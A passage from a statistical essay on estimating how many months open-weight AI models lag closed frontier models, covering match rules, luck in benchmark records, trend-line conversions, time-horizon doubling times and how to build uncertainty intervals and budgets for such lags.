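(26 + 83 + 39)² / (26² + 83² + 39²) = 2.4.

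The average includes every day of those five months, so the small number of releases doesn't matter if the goal is only to describe that period. It matters when someone uses the average as the typical lag or expects the next five months to be similar. A standard error calculated as if the 148 days were independent would be about eight times too small.

Other published lags have the same problem. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for cyber capability describes the position of one model, GLM-5.3. Raschka's 93-day lag for open-weight models on 3 December depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro alone. The LessWrong study has roughly 110 lags, but a strong release such as DeepSeek R1 can account for several of them because it crosses thresholds on many benchmarks at once. Counting each pair of models only once per benchmark removes some of this repetition, but the same pair can still appear on several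 of the 17 benchmarks. Adding benchmarks improves the measurement of each model without increasing the number of releases behind the estimate.

Estimated trends in the lag are even less reliable than estimated averages. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted in its title when open-weight models would catch up. On that day, Raschka still measured a three-month lag. When Doubleword repeated its analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately.

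### Luck in record scores

The amount of luck in a record score depends on how many models compete for it. If k models are equally capable, the highest of their scores is too high by an average of

bias = c × SE × √(1 − r),

where SE is the standard error of one score and r is the correlation between the models' errors. The constant c depends on k.

| Number of equally capable models | c |
|---|---|
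| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

Models usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this bias on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and results from 173 systems, they repeatedly drew a random sample of 268 tasks and ranked the systems again. Each time, they compared the top system's score on the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. They estimated the bias as the average amount by which the sample score exceeded the full score, scaled down to allow for the smaller sample.

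The two leading systems were tied at 79.2%, and the method reduced both scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the record releases that an analyst would use to date the frontier may therefore reflect luck more than progress.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, picking the winner on one half and testing it on the other. The winner's score was 2.4 points too high on average before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. The correction accounts for the choice of tasks but not for random variation in a model's answers between runs, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

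The number of close competitors matters more than the total number of models. One LiveBench score had 81 models but a clear leader, and its correction was only about 0.1 points. The airline test in Tau2-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, had seven models and only 50 tasks, and five of the models were too close to separate. The correction lowered its top score by 3.1 points.

A lucky high score delays the match if it belongs to the leader and brings it forward if it belongs to the follower. The side with more strong models on the benchmark has more chances of a lucky score, so it gains more. The LessWrong study warns that this bias could favour closed models. The two sides' biases cancel out on average if both have the same number of close competitors and equally noisy scores.

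Testing one model at several settings also gives it extra chances at a high score. Epoch AI's October 2025 data lists GPT-5 at 150.00 with medium reasoning effort and 148.45 with high effort. More reasoning should not make a model weaker, so the difference is probably noise, and using the higher score raises the target. The May 2026 table avoids this by pooling the settings. The Progress Index that Raschka uses doesn't pool them, which gives an advantage to models tested at more settings.

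A false record can also hide real ones, since later models have to beat it to count as records. Solar Mini, an open-weight model from early 2024, would have been a record in yaroslavvb's data because the index gave it a higher score than Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B. Judging those three models to be stronger, yaroslavvb excluded Solar Mini by hand and noted that the index is noisy for very weak models. The decision seems right, but it affects one of only 24 candidate records. Luck can't explain most of the others, because if all 324 models had been equally good and had arrived in random order, we would expect only about six records (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/324).

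### Noise and waiting together

A follower that is truly level with the leader fails the exact rule half the time. Because published scores often don't change, it typically keeps failing until its next release, R months later. If that release is certain to pass, the 50% chance of waiting another R months adds R/2 months to the average lag. Combined with the ordinary wait for a release, this could make a follower appear R months further behind than it is.

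But noise can also make a match come too early. A follower slightly behind the leader may match it by luck one release before actually catching up. A follower that releases models often and improves a little each time gets several chances to match early, and the analyst records the first match.

The table shows the average result in a made-up case. The follower improves by one point every 30 days, the score of each of its releases has its own random error with a standard error of two points, and the leader's score is exact. A positive number means the measured match comes later than the real one.

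| Time between releases | Effect of waiting | Effect of noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | +15 days | −30 days | −15 days |
| 45 days | +23 days | −20 days | +3 days |
| 60 days | +30 days | −14 days | +16 days |
| 120 days | +60 days | −3 days | +57 days |

The two effects nearly cancel when the follower releases a model about every six weeks. With rarer releases, the effect of waiting is larger, and the effect of noise almost disappears because noise is about as likely to make a match early as late. An individual lag estimate can still be wrong by a whole release interval in either direction.

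Luck in the leader's score can matter more than either of these. If that score is the best of five equally capable models, each with an independent standard error of two points, the target is 2.3 points too high. The follower needs about 70 days to make up the difference, so every total in the table rises by that much.

Kimi K2.5 is a real example of how noise and infrequent releases combine. Scoring two points higher would have moved its starting point from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, which was released 103 days later. Kimi K2.6 didn't replace it for 83 days, so the average lag over the 148 days would have fallen by 103 × 83 / 148, or 58 days. GLM-5.1 needed far less luck to match GPT-5, which would have moved its starting point to GPT-5 Pro, 61 days later. But Kimi K2.6 arrived 13 days after GLM-5.1, so the average would have fallen by only five days.

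## Using trend lines to turn points into months

The main alternative to comparing single releases is to draw a straight line through each group's record scores and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The slope of the leader's line is the number of points it gains per month, so

lag = score gap / slope.

If a follower is six points below the leader's trend line and the line rises by 1.2 points a month, the lag is five months. The line estimates the leader's progress between releases, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between the newest closed model that the follower has beaten and the first one it hasn't, a choice that changes the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days. But the lag then depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

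### Reading a lag off the ECI trend line

Epoch AI fits a line of this kind to the ECI. In data from 1 September 2026, the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was only six points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024. A three-point error in a score corresponds to 2.4 months at 15 points a year and 2.6 months at 14.

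The reasoning line passes through 13 record releases, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. For each open-weight model, the table gives the number of months from the date the line reached the model's score to the model's listed release date. The last column shows the result of applying the exact match rule to the same scores.

| Open-weight model | ECI score | Lag behind the trend line | First closed model at least as good | Lag between releases |
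|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.24 | 9.2 months | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 7.6 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 8.6 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.1 months | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

The trend line gives a longer lag every time. Some of the difference is intended, since a leader usually passes a score before it releases a model that beats it, but that can't explain all of it. The line reached 151.00, the score of Kimi K2.6, on 31 August 2025. More than five weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which set a new record with only 150.29. The records of autumn 2025 were one to two points below the line, so for those months the line is higher than the score of any public model from a closed developer.

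### The error in a ratio

Both the score gap and the slope are estimates. If their errors are independent and fairly small, the standard error of the lag is approximately

SE(lag) = √((SE(gap) / slope)² + (lag × SE(slope) / slope)²).

The first term is the score error converted from points into months. The second term is proportional to the lag, so a slope that is uncertain by 10% makes the lag uncertain by 10%. The longer the lag, the more of its uncertainty comes from the slope rather than the scores.

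Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3's score, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.5 points, or 1.3 months. Refitting the line to the 13 records gives a standard error of about 0.6 points a year for the slope. That is 4% of the slope, which translates to a standard error of only 0.2 months in a lag of 5.1 months. The combined standard error is still about 1.3 months, so the 90% interval for the lag is roughly three to seven months.

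The approximate formula always gives a range of equal width on both sides. This is wrong when the slope is poorly known, because dividing by a slope that might be close to zero can produce a very long lag. The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out an interval for ratios that avoids the problem. It tests every possible lag in turn. If the true lag is L months, the gap should equal L times the slope, apart from chance error. The 95% interval contains every L for which

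|gap − L × slope| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE(gap)² + L² × SE(slope)²).

The table compares the two methods in a made-up case, with a gap of six points (standard error 1.5) and a slope of 1.2 points a month.

| Standard error of the slope | 95% interval from the approximate formula | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points a month | 2.5 to 7.5 months | 2.5 to 7.5 months |
| 0.3 points a month | 1.5 to 8.5 months | 2.3 to 10.9 months |
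| 0.6 points a month | −0.5 to 10.5 months | 1.9 to about 250 months |

If the slope's standard error is above about 0.61, the data are consistent with a leader that isn't improving at all, and Fieller's interval has no upper limit. An absurdly high upper limit is a useful warning that the slope is too uncertain to divide by. For the ECI line, whose slope is well measured, the approximate formula is good enough.

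### Two slopes give more than one lag

If the follower's line has a different slope from the leader's, the horizontal distance between them depends on the score at which the analyst measures it. The open-weight records in Epoch AI's table, from DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, have a fitted slope of 10.4 points a year, against 14.2 for the closed-model line. The lag between the two lines grows by about nine days per point, from 5.2 months at a score of 145 to 6.7 months at 150 and 7.7 months at 153.

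Even on a single date, the lag in months depends on which line's slope is used. On 16 July 2026, the closed line was 9.4 points above the open line. Dividing by the closed line's slope gives 8.0 months, which is how long ago the closed line was at the open line's current height. Dividing by the open line's slope gives 10.9 months, which is a forecast of how long the open line would take to reach the closed line's current height. A report that converts points to months this way should state which slope it used.

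The difference between the slopes is also sensitive to a single model, Kimi K3. Without it, the open slope would be 9.1 points a year, and the lag at a score of 150 would be a month longer. The fitted lines suggest that open-weight models are falling further behind, but Kimi K3, the newest of them, was closer to the closed line than any other model in the first table.

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI fits one line to the record-setting American models and another to the Chinese ones. According to CAISI's July 2026 report, both lines start with o1, when frontier models began to reason. The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro also used trend lines and found that the American frontier tended to lead the Chinese one by about eight months.

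The May report also compares DeepSeek V4 with its nearest match, GPT-5, which performed about as well on CAISI's tests and which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. That gap agrees with the trend-line estimate, which is somewhat reassuring. But both results come from the same scores, so any fault in the scores would affect both.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, at 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task as DeepSeek V4. The report doesn't give the slope of the American trend line, but if GPT-5.5 lies on it, a lag of eight months implies a slope of 460 / 8, or about 57 points a month. The margin on the gap is √(28² + 28²), or 40 points, which is equivalent to 0.7 months at that slope. Based on the stated errors alone, the lag would be between 7.3 and 8.7 months.

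That range leaves out the uncertainty in the slope, which is much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out 77 days before GPT-5.5. The American score rose by 261 points between the two releases, or 103 points a month. At that rate, 460 points is only 4.5 months.

Eight months is a better estimate than 4.5 months of how old DeepSeek V4's capabilities were. The shorter lag would mean that American models first reached 800 in early December 2025, but GPT-5 was already at about that level in August. Assuming GPT-5 would have scored 800, American models gained about 33 points a month from August to February and 103 a month from February to April. To estimate how old a follower's capabilities are, an analyst needs the average slope across the whole gap. The faster rate would be useful for estimating how soon a follower could close the gap if it began to improve as quickly as the leaders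 just had.

CAISI named GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as the model comparable to GLM-5.2 but didn't state a lag in months. GLM-5.2 was released 6.1 months after GPT-5.2. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4, counted from GPT-5, gives 8.5 months. For cyber capabilities, the model comparable to GLM-5.2 was Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months before it.

The July charts shade a Working–Hotelling band around each trend line. CAISI rejects, at the 95% confidence level, any straight trend that leaves the band at any point. A horizontal line drawn across such a band at the follower's score gives the range of dates on which the leader's line could have reached that score. This range is closely related to Fieller's interval. For Kimi K3 and Epoch AI's closed line, it would be about one month either way, before allowing for error in Kimi K3's own score. The band assumes that the true trend is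 straight, so it doesn't account for a change in pace like the one that seems to have happened between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

### Task length and doubling times

Some lags come from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts fit the line to their logarithms, and the slope becomes a doubling time:

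lag = log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon) × doubling time.

A leader with twice the follower's horizon is one doubling time ahead.

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, in what it calls a simplified reproduction. It gives doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open ones, and says that the lag implies a 1.74-fold difference in task length. That difference is 0.80 doublings, which take 4.4 months at the closed models' pace and 3.1 months at the open models' pace. Mozilla's estimate therefore measures how long ago the closed trend line was at the open models' current task length. Open models would reach the closed models' current task length in 3.1 months if they kept up their own pace.

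METR's own doubling times would give a different number of months for the same ratio. METR (2026) published two versions of them in January, one from before it changed its set of tasks and one from after.

| Doubling time | Lag for a ratio of 1.74 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla, closed models: 5.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, open models: 3.9 months | 3.1 months |
| METR, old tasks, since 2023: 165 days | 4.3 months |
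| METR, new tasks, since 2023: 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 3.4 months (2.8 to 4.2) |
| METR, new tasks, since 2024: 89 days | 2.3 months |

The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 mainly because the tasks changed, not because new models were added. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. It says this range is too narrow because the calculation treats the human completion times as exactly known.

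If Mozilla's two doubling times both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then take the lead. The ECI lines instead show closed models pulling ahead, and that result probably deserves more weight. METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, includes no open-weight model added after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so Mozilla's open line probably depends on a handful of models, all from 2025 or earlier.

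The horizons of individual models are even less certain than the doubling time. METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5 (interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 170 to 729). Each interval spans about two doublings, or nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those are guesses, and that the best models solve nearly everything else.

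The ratio of two horizons should be more precise than either horizon alone because both models attempt the same tasks, but some errors don't cancel. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Lowering only the leader's horizon by 20% would shorten the lag by 1.4 months.

The time horizon has also become less useful for measuring how far ahead the strongest models are. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 when it last updated the page. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

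### What smoothing gains

A lag measured with a fitted line depends much less on any one of the leader's releases than a lag counted between release dates. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5, the first closed model ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the ECI would be GPT-5 Pro, and the lag between release dates would be 61 days shorter. Removing any one of the 13 records from the trend line changes the lag by about six days at most.

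A trend line can also give an estimate when no leading model performs about as well as the follower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, which puts DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind. On a longer simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and wasn't at the frontier for cyber tasks, so the comparison only shows that the lag was more than seven months. If enough earlier models were tested on the same exercise, a trend line could estimate the lag in months.

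### When progress isn't steady

Trend lines assume steady progress, and the evidence is increasingly against that assumption. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon. Two separate lines described these measures best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted scores almost as well. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

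When a trend breaks into two lines, the lag can depend on which line the analyst uses. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from December 2024, scored 133.12 on the ECI. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line reached that score in October 2024, so the model was 2.5 months behind. The reasoning line begins at 137.3 in September 2024, but if the analyst extends it backwards, it passes 133.12 in May, which gives a lag of seven months.

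More recent progress may have broken the trend again. *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI by 11 November 2026. The line fitted to September's data predicts 168 for that date, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record. A single result at the edge of that range could be chance, and the index may have shifted since September. But the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) likewise estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

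In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A follower that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's is eight months behind by the first estimate and 4.7 months behind by the second.

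When progress accelerates, a straight line is too high in the middle of the period, so it dates the leader's middling scores too early and overstates the follower's lag. This may be what happened to Kimi K2.6 in the first table. Later releases can also change old lags. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174, months after Kimi K3's launch in July. Adding it to the fit raises the slope to 15.6 points a year and moves the date on which the line reached Kimi K3's score from 10 February 2026 to 19 January, so Kimi K3's lag at launch grows from 5.1 months to 5.8.

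A simple compromise is to join neighbouring records with straight segments, as Epoch AI did in one of its checks. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and the segment joining those two models reached its score in mid-October 2025. This gives a lag of 6.1 months, compared with 5.0 from release dates and 7.6 from the trend line. Later releases can't change this estimate unless someone refits the index, but an error in either neighbouring score affects it more than it would affect an estimate from a fitted line. This method seems the better choice when a follower's score falls between two of the leader's records, though forecasts still require a fitted slope.

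When the leader improves faster, each month of lag also represents a larger gap in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. That was fewer months than for earlier open models, "but the months are denser now", thezvi wrote. A five-month lag is a gap of about six ECI points if the leader gains 14 points a year, and about 11 if it gains 27.

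## Putting an interval around a lag and around a change in it

Most published lags are given as a single number or a loose range, and the ranges describe different things, such as the spread between two tests or between several models. Readers can easily mistake these spreads for confidence intervals.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average score gap at 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. An average gap of 0 is hard to believe. It would mean that open-weight models were level with closed ones on average from January 2023 to October 2025, but GPT-4 was more than eight points ahead of every open-weight model throughout the second half of 2023. The score gap's interval may partly describe how much the gap varied from date to date.

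For May 2026, Epoch AI estimates a score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, but gives no interval for its four-month lag estimate. Dividing the score interval by the slope of the closed frontier doesn't give a usable one. At 14 points a year, 7 to 11 points is 6.0 to 9.4 months, which excludes four. The score gap counts every point of difference, while under the four-month estimate an open-weight model can be two or three points behind and still count as a match.

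The "4 to 7 months" in AISI's July 2026 analysis is the range between GLM-5.2's results on narrow cyber tasks and its results on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the simulated-attack results as weaker evidence because it has only a few of those simulations.

Barry's "6–7 months" for cyber capability is how long ago the closed frontier was at GLM-5.3's score. That range is almost certainly too narrow to be a 90% interval for the lag. A 90% interval one month wide requires a standard error of 0.3 months, or about a third of an ECI point at the general index's slope. The standard error of Kimi K3's score on the general index was about 1.5 points, and a specialised index uses fewer benchmarks. The range looks more like a central estimate rounded to the nearest month or so.

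### A procedure

An interval for a lag should show how different the estimate could have been if the tests and releases had turned out differently, with the definition of the lag unchanged. Here is one way to build it.

1. Write down the match rule, the dates to subtract, the models included and the period covered.
2. For each benchmark, draw a new set of tasks at random, with replacement, and give every model its own results on those tasks. If models attempted each task several times, redraw the attempts too.
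3. Draw a new set of benchmarks in the same way and refit the index.
4. Vary the releases.
5. Recompute the whole lag, including which models hold records and which of them the follower has matched. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least a thousand times. The middle 90% of the results is the interval.
6. Return to step 1, switch to another match rule or pair of dates that a reasonable analyst could have picked, and run everything again. Report these results next to the interval, not inside it.

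Resampling tasks accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark's designers included. Every model must be scored on the same resampled tasks, and if many tasks come from one source, as in SWE-Bench Verified, it is better to resample whole sources.

Redrawing benchmarks captures a different kind of luck, which is how well the mix of skills in the index suits the follower. Open-weight models were about four months behind on the general index in early 2026, but Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. An index with more tests like that would have given a longer lag.

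Epoch AI's May 2026 bootstrap, which redraws individual scores, falls somewhere between steps 2 and 3. Suppose one benchmark overstates the ability of all open-weight models because their developers trained heavily for it. Redrawing whole benchmarks would sometimes leave that benchmark out, which would show how much the lag depends on it. Redrawing individual scores usually removes only a few of its results, so it understates this kind of error.

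None of these methods can detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as open-weight developers training more heavily for public tests, because the bias would remain in every resample.

### Why the whole lag has to be recomputed

The standard error of a score can be converted into months when the lag is measured from a trend line, but not when it is measured from release dates, because the lag then changes in jumps.

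Resampled lags can cluster at widely separated values, as Kimi K2.5 shows. Suppose that a match means being within 2.5 points, which is about what Epoch AI's rule amounts to, and that the scores of the open-weight models have independent errors of 1.5 points relative to the closed ones. For the period when Kimi K2.5 was the newest open-weight record, the lag would be measured from Gemini 3 Pro in about two thirds of resamples, as in the real data, and from GPT-5 in about a quarter. Measuring from GPT-5 makes the lag 103 days longer, and hardly any resamples would give a lag between those two values.

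The record-holder can also differ between resamples. In some, Kimi K2.5 scores lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, so the older model remains the best available. An analyst who fixed the list of record-holders in advance would miss this and treat Kimi K2.5's low score as the best available, even though users could have kept using DeepSeek-V3.2.

The significance rule is harder to bootstrap because it needs a standard error inside every resample, which means a bootstrap within a bootstrap. Epoch AI's newer, Bayesian version of the ECI could avoid this. Bogaart and colleagues report that it can give the probability that one model is more capable than another. The probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. Under a 5% rule, Opus 5.5 would count as level with Astra, but Fable 5.1 would not.

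These probabilities come from many joint draws of all the models' scores. Anyone with the draws could compute a lag from each one and get the interval from the resulting lags.

### Resampling releases

Step 4 is the hardest. Drawing releases with replacement, the method used for tasks, fails here because the rebuilt frontiers can be lower than the real ones but never higher. Each release is missing from about 37% of resamples, and drawing a record twice has no effect on a frontier.

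A simpler check is to leave out one release at a time. With the 2.5-point margin, the scores that Epoch AI published in May give an average lag of 4.3 months.

| Release left out | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 3.8 |

Kimi K2.5 affects the headline lag estimate far more than any other model. If Moonshot had not released it, the estimate would have been closer to six months than to four, with every other model unchanged.

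Another option is to resample the stretches of time during which the lag had the same starting point. There were three, with average lags of 160, 111 and 149 days. They allow only ten different combinations, and none can give an average below 3.6 months or above 5.2, so the resulting interval is too narrow. If no stretch contains a long period without open-weight releases, no resample will contain one either.

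It makes more sense to take the spread from a longer history. Raschka lists the lags at release of five flagship open-weight models from 2024 to 2026: 71, 130, 95, 175 and 64 days. Their standard deviation is 46 days, or 1.5 months. Epoch AI's average is equivalent to one of about 2.4 independent observations, so the standard error from having so few releases is roughly 1.5 / √2.4, or 1.0 month.

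This figure is rough because Raschka uses a different index and the exact match rule, and because part of the spread in those five lags is score noise, which should count only once in a budget. But it agrees fairly well with the table, where leaving out one release changes the average by 0 to 1.6 months.

### An uncertainty budget for the four-month figure

The budget below starts from the same 2.5-point margin and average of 4.3 months.

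| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the lag | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Match rule | 3.8 to 7.0 months | Choice |
| Dates | 3.7 to 5.6 months | Choice |
| Score noise | Standard error of 0.9 months, or about 1.8 if the errors are shared | Random error |
| Few releases | Standard error of about 1.0 month | Random error |

The match-rule row covers margins from three points down to zero. Epoch AI's own two versions, at four and six months, fall inside it.

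The low end for the dates is the average lag of the three new open-weight records on the days they came out. The high end is still the daily average, but with the lag counted from the newest closed record that the open-weight model had matched instead of the first one it hadn't matched.

The 0.9 months for score noise assumes independent errors of 1.5 points. If all the open-weight scores were wrong in the same direction, the effect would be larger, because it would be the same as changing the margin for every model at once. An extra 1.5 points would cut the lag to about three months, and 1.5 points fewer would raise it to about 6.5 months, so it matters whether the resampling uses whole benchmarks or single scores.

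Epoch AI's September 2026 data offers a partial check on this row because it contains new scores for the same models from an actual refit. Over the same five months, the estimate with a 2.5-point margin is almost unchanged at 4.2 months. With a two-point margin, it rises from 4.3 months to 5.1 because the score difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Pro grew from 1.99 points to 2.07. The later switch to the Bayesian method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so estimates this close to a threshold could easily change again.

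The two random errors can be combined, if they are roughly independent:

√(0.9² + 1.0²) = 1.3 months.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.645 gives a margin of about 2.2 months, so the 90% interval around four months runs from roughly two to six months. With shared score errors, it would run from about one to seven months. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which fits such lumpy results only crudely, and each end of the interval could be off by half a month or more.

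The two choices don't belong in that square root, because analysts don't pick a match rule at random and averaging several rules would not approach a true value. An analyst who wants the date of an equal or better score needs the exact rule. The lenient rules, which give lower figures, measure something else.

Choices can also all shift the estimate in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Someone who wants a short lag can take the lenient option every time. With the same scores, models and five months, a three-point margin and release-day lags give 3.1 months, while the exact rule, counted from the newest matched record, gives 8.6 months.

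### Is four months different from 3.5?

Epoch AI correctly describes its May 2026 estimate of the gap as slightly larger than its October 2025 estimate, but the difference between the two is not evidence that the lag grew.

If the October interval is a normal 90% interval, its standard error is (5.3 − 1.1) / (2 × 1.645), or 1.3 months. The budget gives about the same standard error for the May estimate. The half-month difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of √(1.3² + 1.3²), or 1.8 months, and a 90% interval from −2.5 to +3.5 months. The data would fit a lag that had shrunk by two months about as well as one that had grown by three.

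The two estimates also cover different periods, average differently and use different fits of the index, and any of these alone could make them differ by half a month.

An analyst can easily fix some of these problems by applying one set of scores and one match rule to two periods of equal length. The table does this with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, for 1 January to 28 May in both years.

| Margin in ECI points | 2025 lag in months | 2026 lag in months | Change in months |
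|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | +3.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.1 | +1.8 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.2 | +3.3 |

The lag grew under all four margins, which is better evidence of an increase than the comparison of 3.5 with 4. But the size of the change depends heavily on the margin. With a three-point margin, the 2025 lag falls sharply because DeepSeek R1, at 139.72, is within 2.95 points of o1 and counts as a match on the day of its release.

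R1 is also the reason for caution about the direction of the change. It came out 34 days after o1 and was the best open-weight model for most of the 2025 period, so the comparison starts from an unusually good moment for open-weight developers. Under the exact rule, the lag already averaged 6.0 months from August to December 2025, so most of the increase had happened by then. Comparing those months with early 2026 would have shown very little change.

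Old tests saturate, which is a reason not to use one fixed test for both periods. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark is a product of its era and that it is a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set. But using a new test for each period makes it impossible to tell a change in the lag from a change in the test. A composite index is a reasonable compromise if the same fit covers both periods and enough models have scores on both the old and the new benchmarks to connect them.

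AISI, by contrast, reports that the lag narrowed. In 2025, its internal tests put open-weight models six to ten months behind on cyber tasks. In 2026, the lags on its narrow tasks were four months for GLM-5.2 and five for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both below the 2025 range. AISI used a 70-task subset of its full suite to keep the comparison with earlier models fair. But the new figures come from only two models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the long simulated attack. AISI says the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The narrowing seems plausible for short cyber tasks, and it doesn't contradict the ECI, which covers other skills.

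### A forecast that the lag would reach zero

The lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Doubleword fitted a line to the lags and extended it. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Repeating the calculation on 18 benchmarks from the same testing company gave a flat average lag of just under five months. Depending on the test, the same method predicted that open-weight models would catch up by Christmas or stay five months behind.

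Raschka's 3 December measurement of 93 days uses the Progress Index, so it can't be compared directly with Doubleword's line. The forecast of zero failed on either index, though, because a lag of zero requires an open-weight model to match the newest closed record, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind it on both. Even an open-weight model that had matched everything except Fable 5.2 would have been 24 days behind on 3 December, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

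The flat average did better, although 93 days is well short of five months.

A straight line was a poor choice for this forecast because it can continue below zero. It would have put open-weight models ahead by the spring of 2027, with a lead that kept growing. The monthly lags that Doubleword fitted also overlap heavily, so the trend was much less certain than the number of months suggests.

An analyst who tests many benchmarks for a change in the lag may find one by chance. If the true lag were constant on 18 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one showed a trend significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Real benchmarks are correlated, so the figure would differ. The fall on the coding index, from 15 months to one or two, is too large to dismiss as luck. Even so, an analyst should choose the benchmark before looking at the trends, or report all of them as Doubleword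 did.

### How many releases it takes to detect a change

Suppose that the lag really did change by two months between one period and the next. The formula for the number of test runs needed to detect a difference in scores applies here too, with the same error rates:

records in each period = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is now the standard deviation of the lags from one record release to another and Δ is the change in the lag. With σ = 46 days, from Raschka's five lags, and Δ = 61 days, the answer is about nine records in each period. It is nearer ten after allowing for the fact that σ is itself an estimate.

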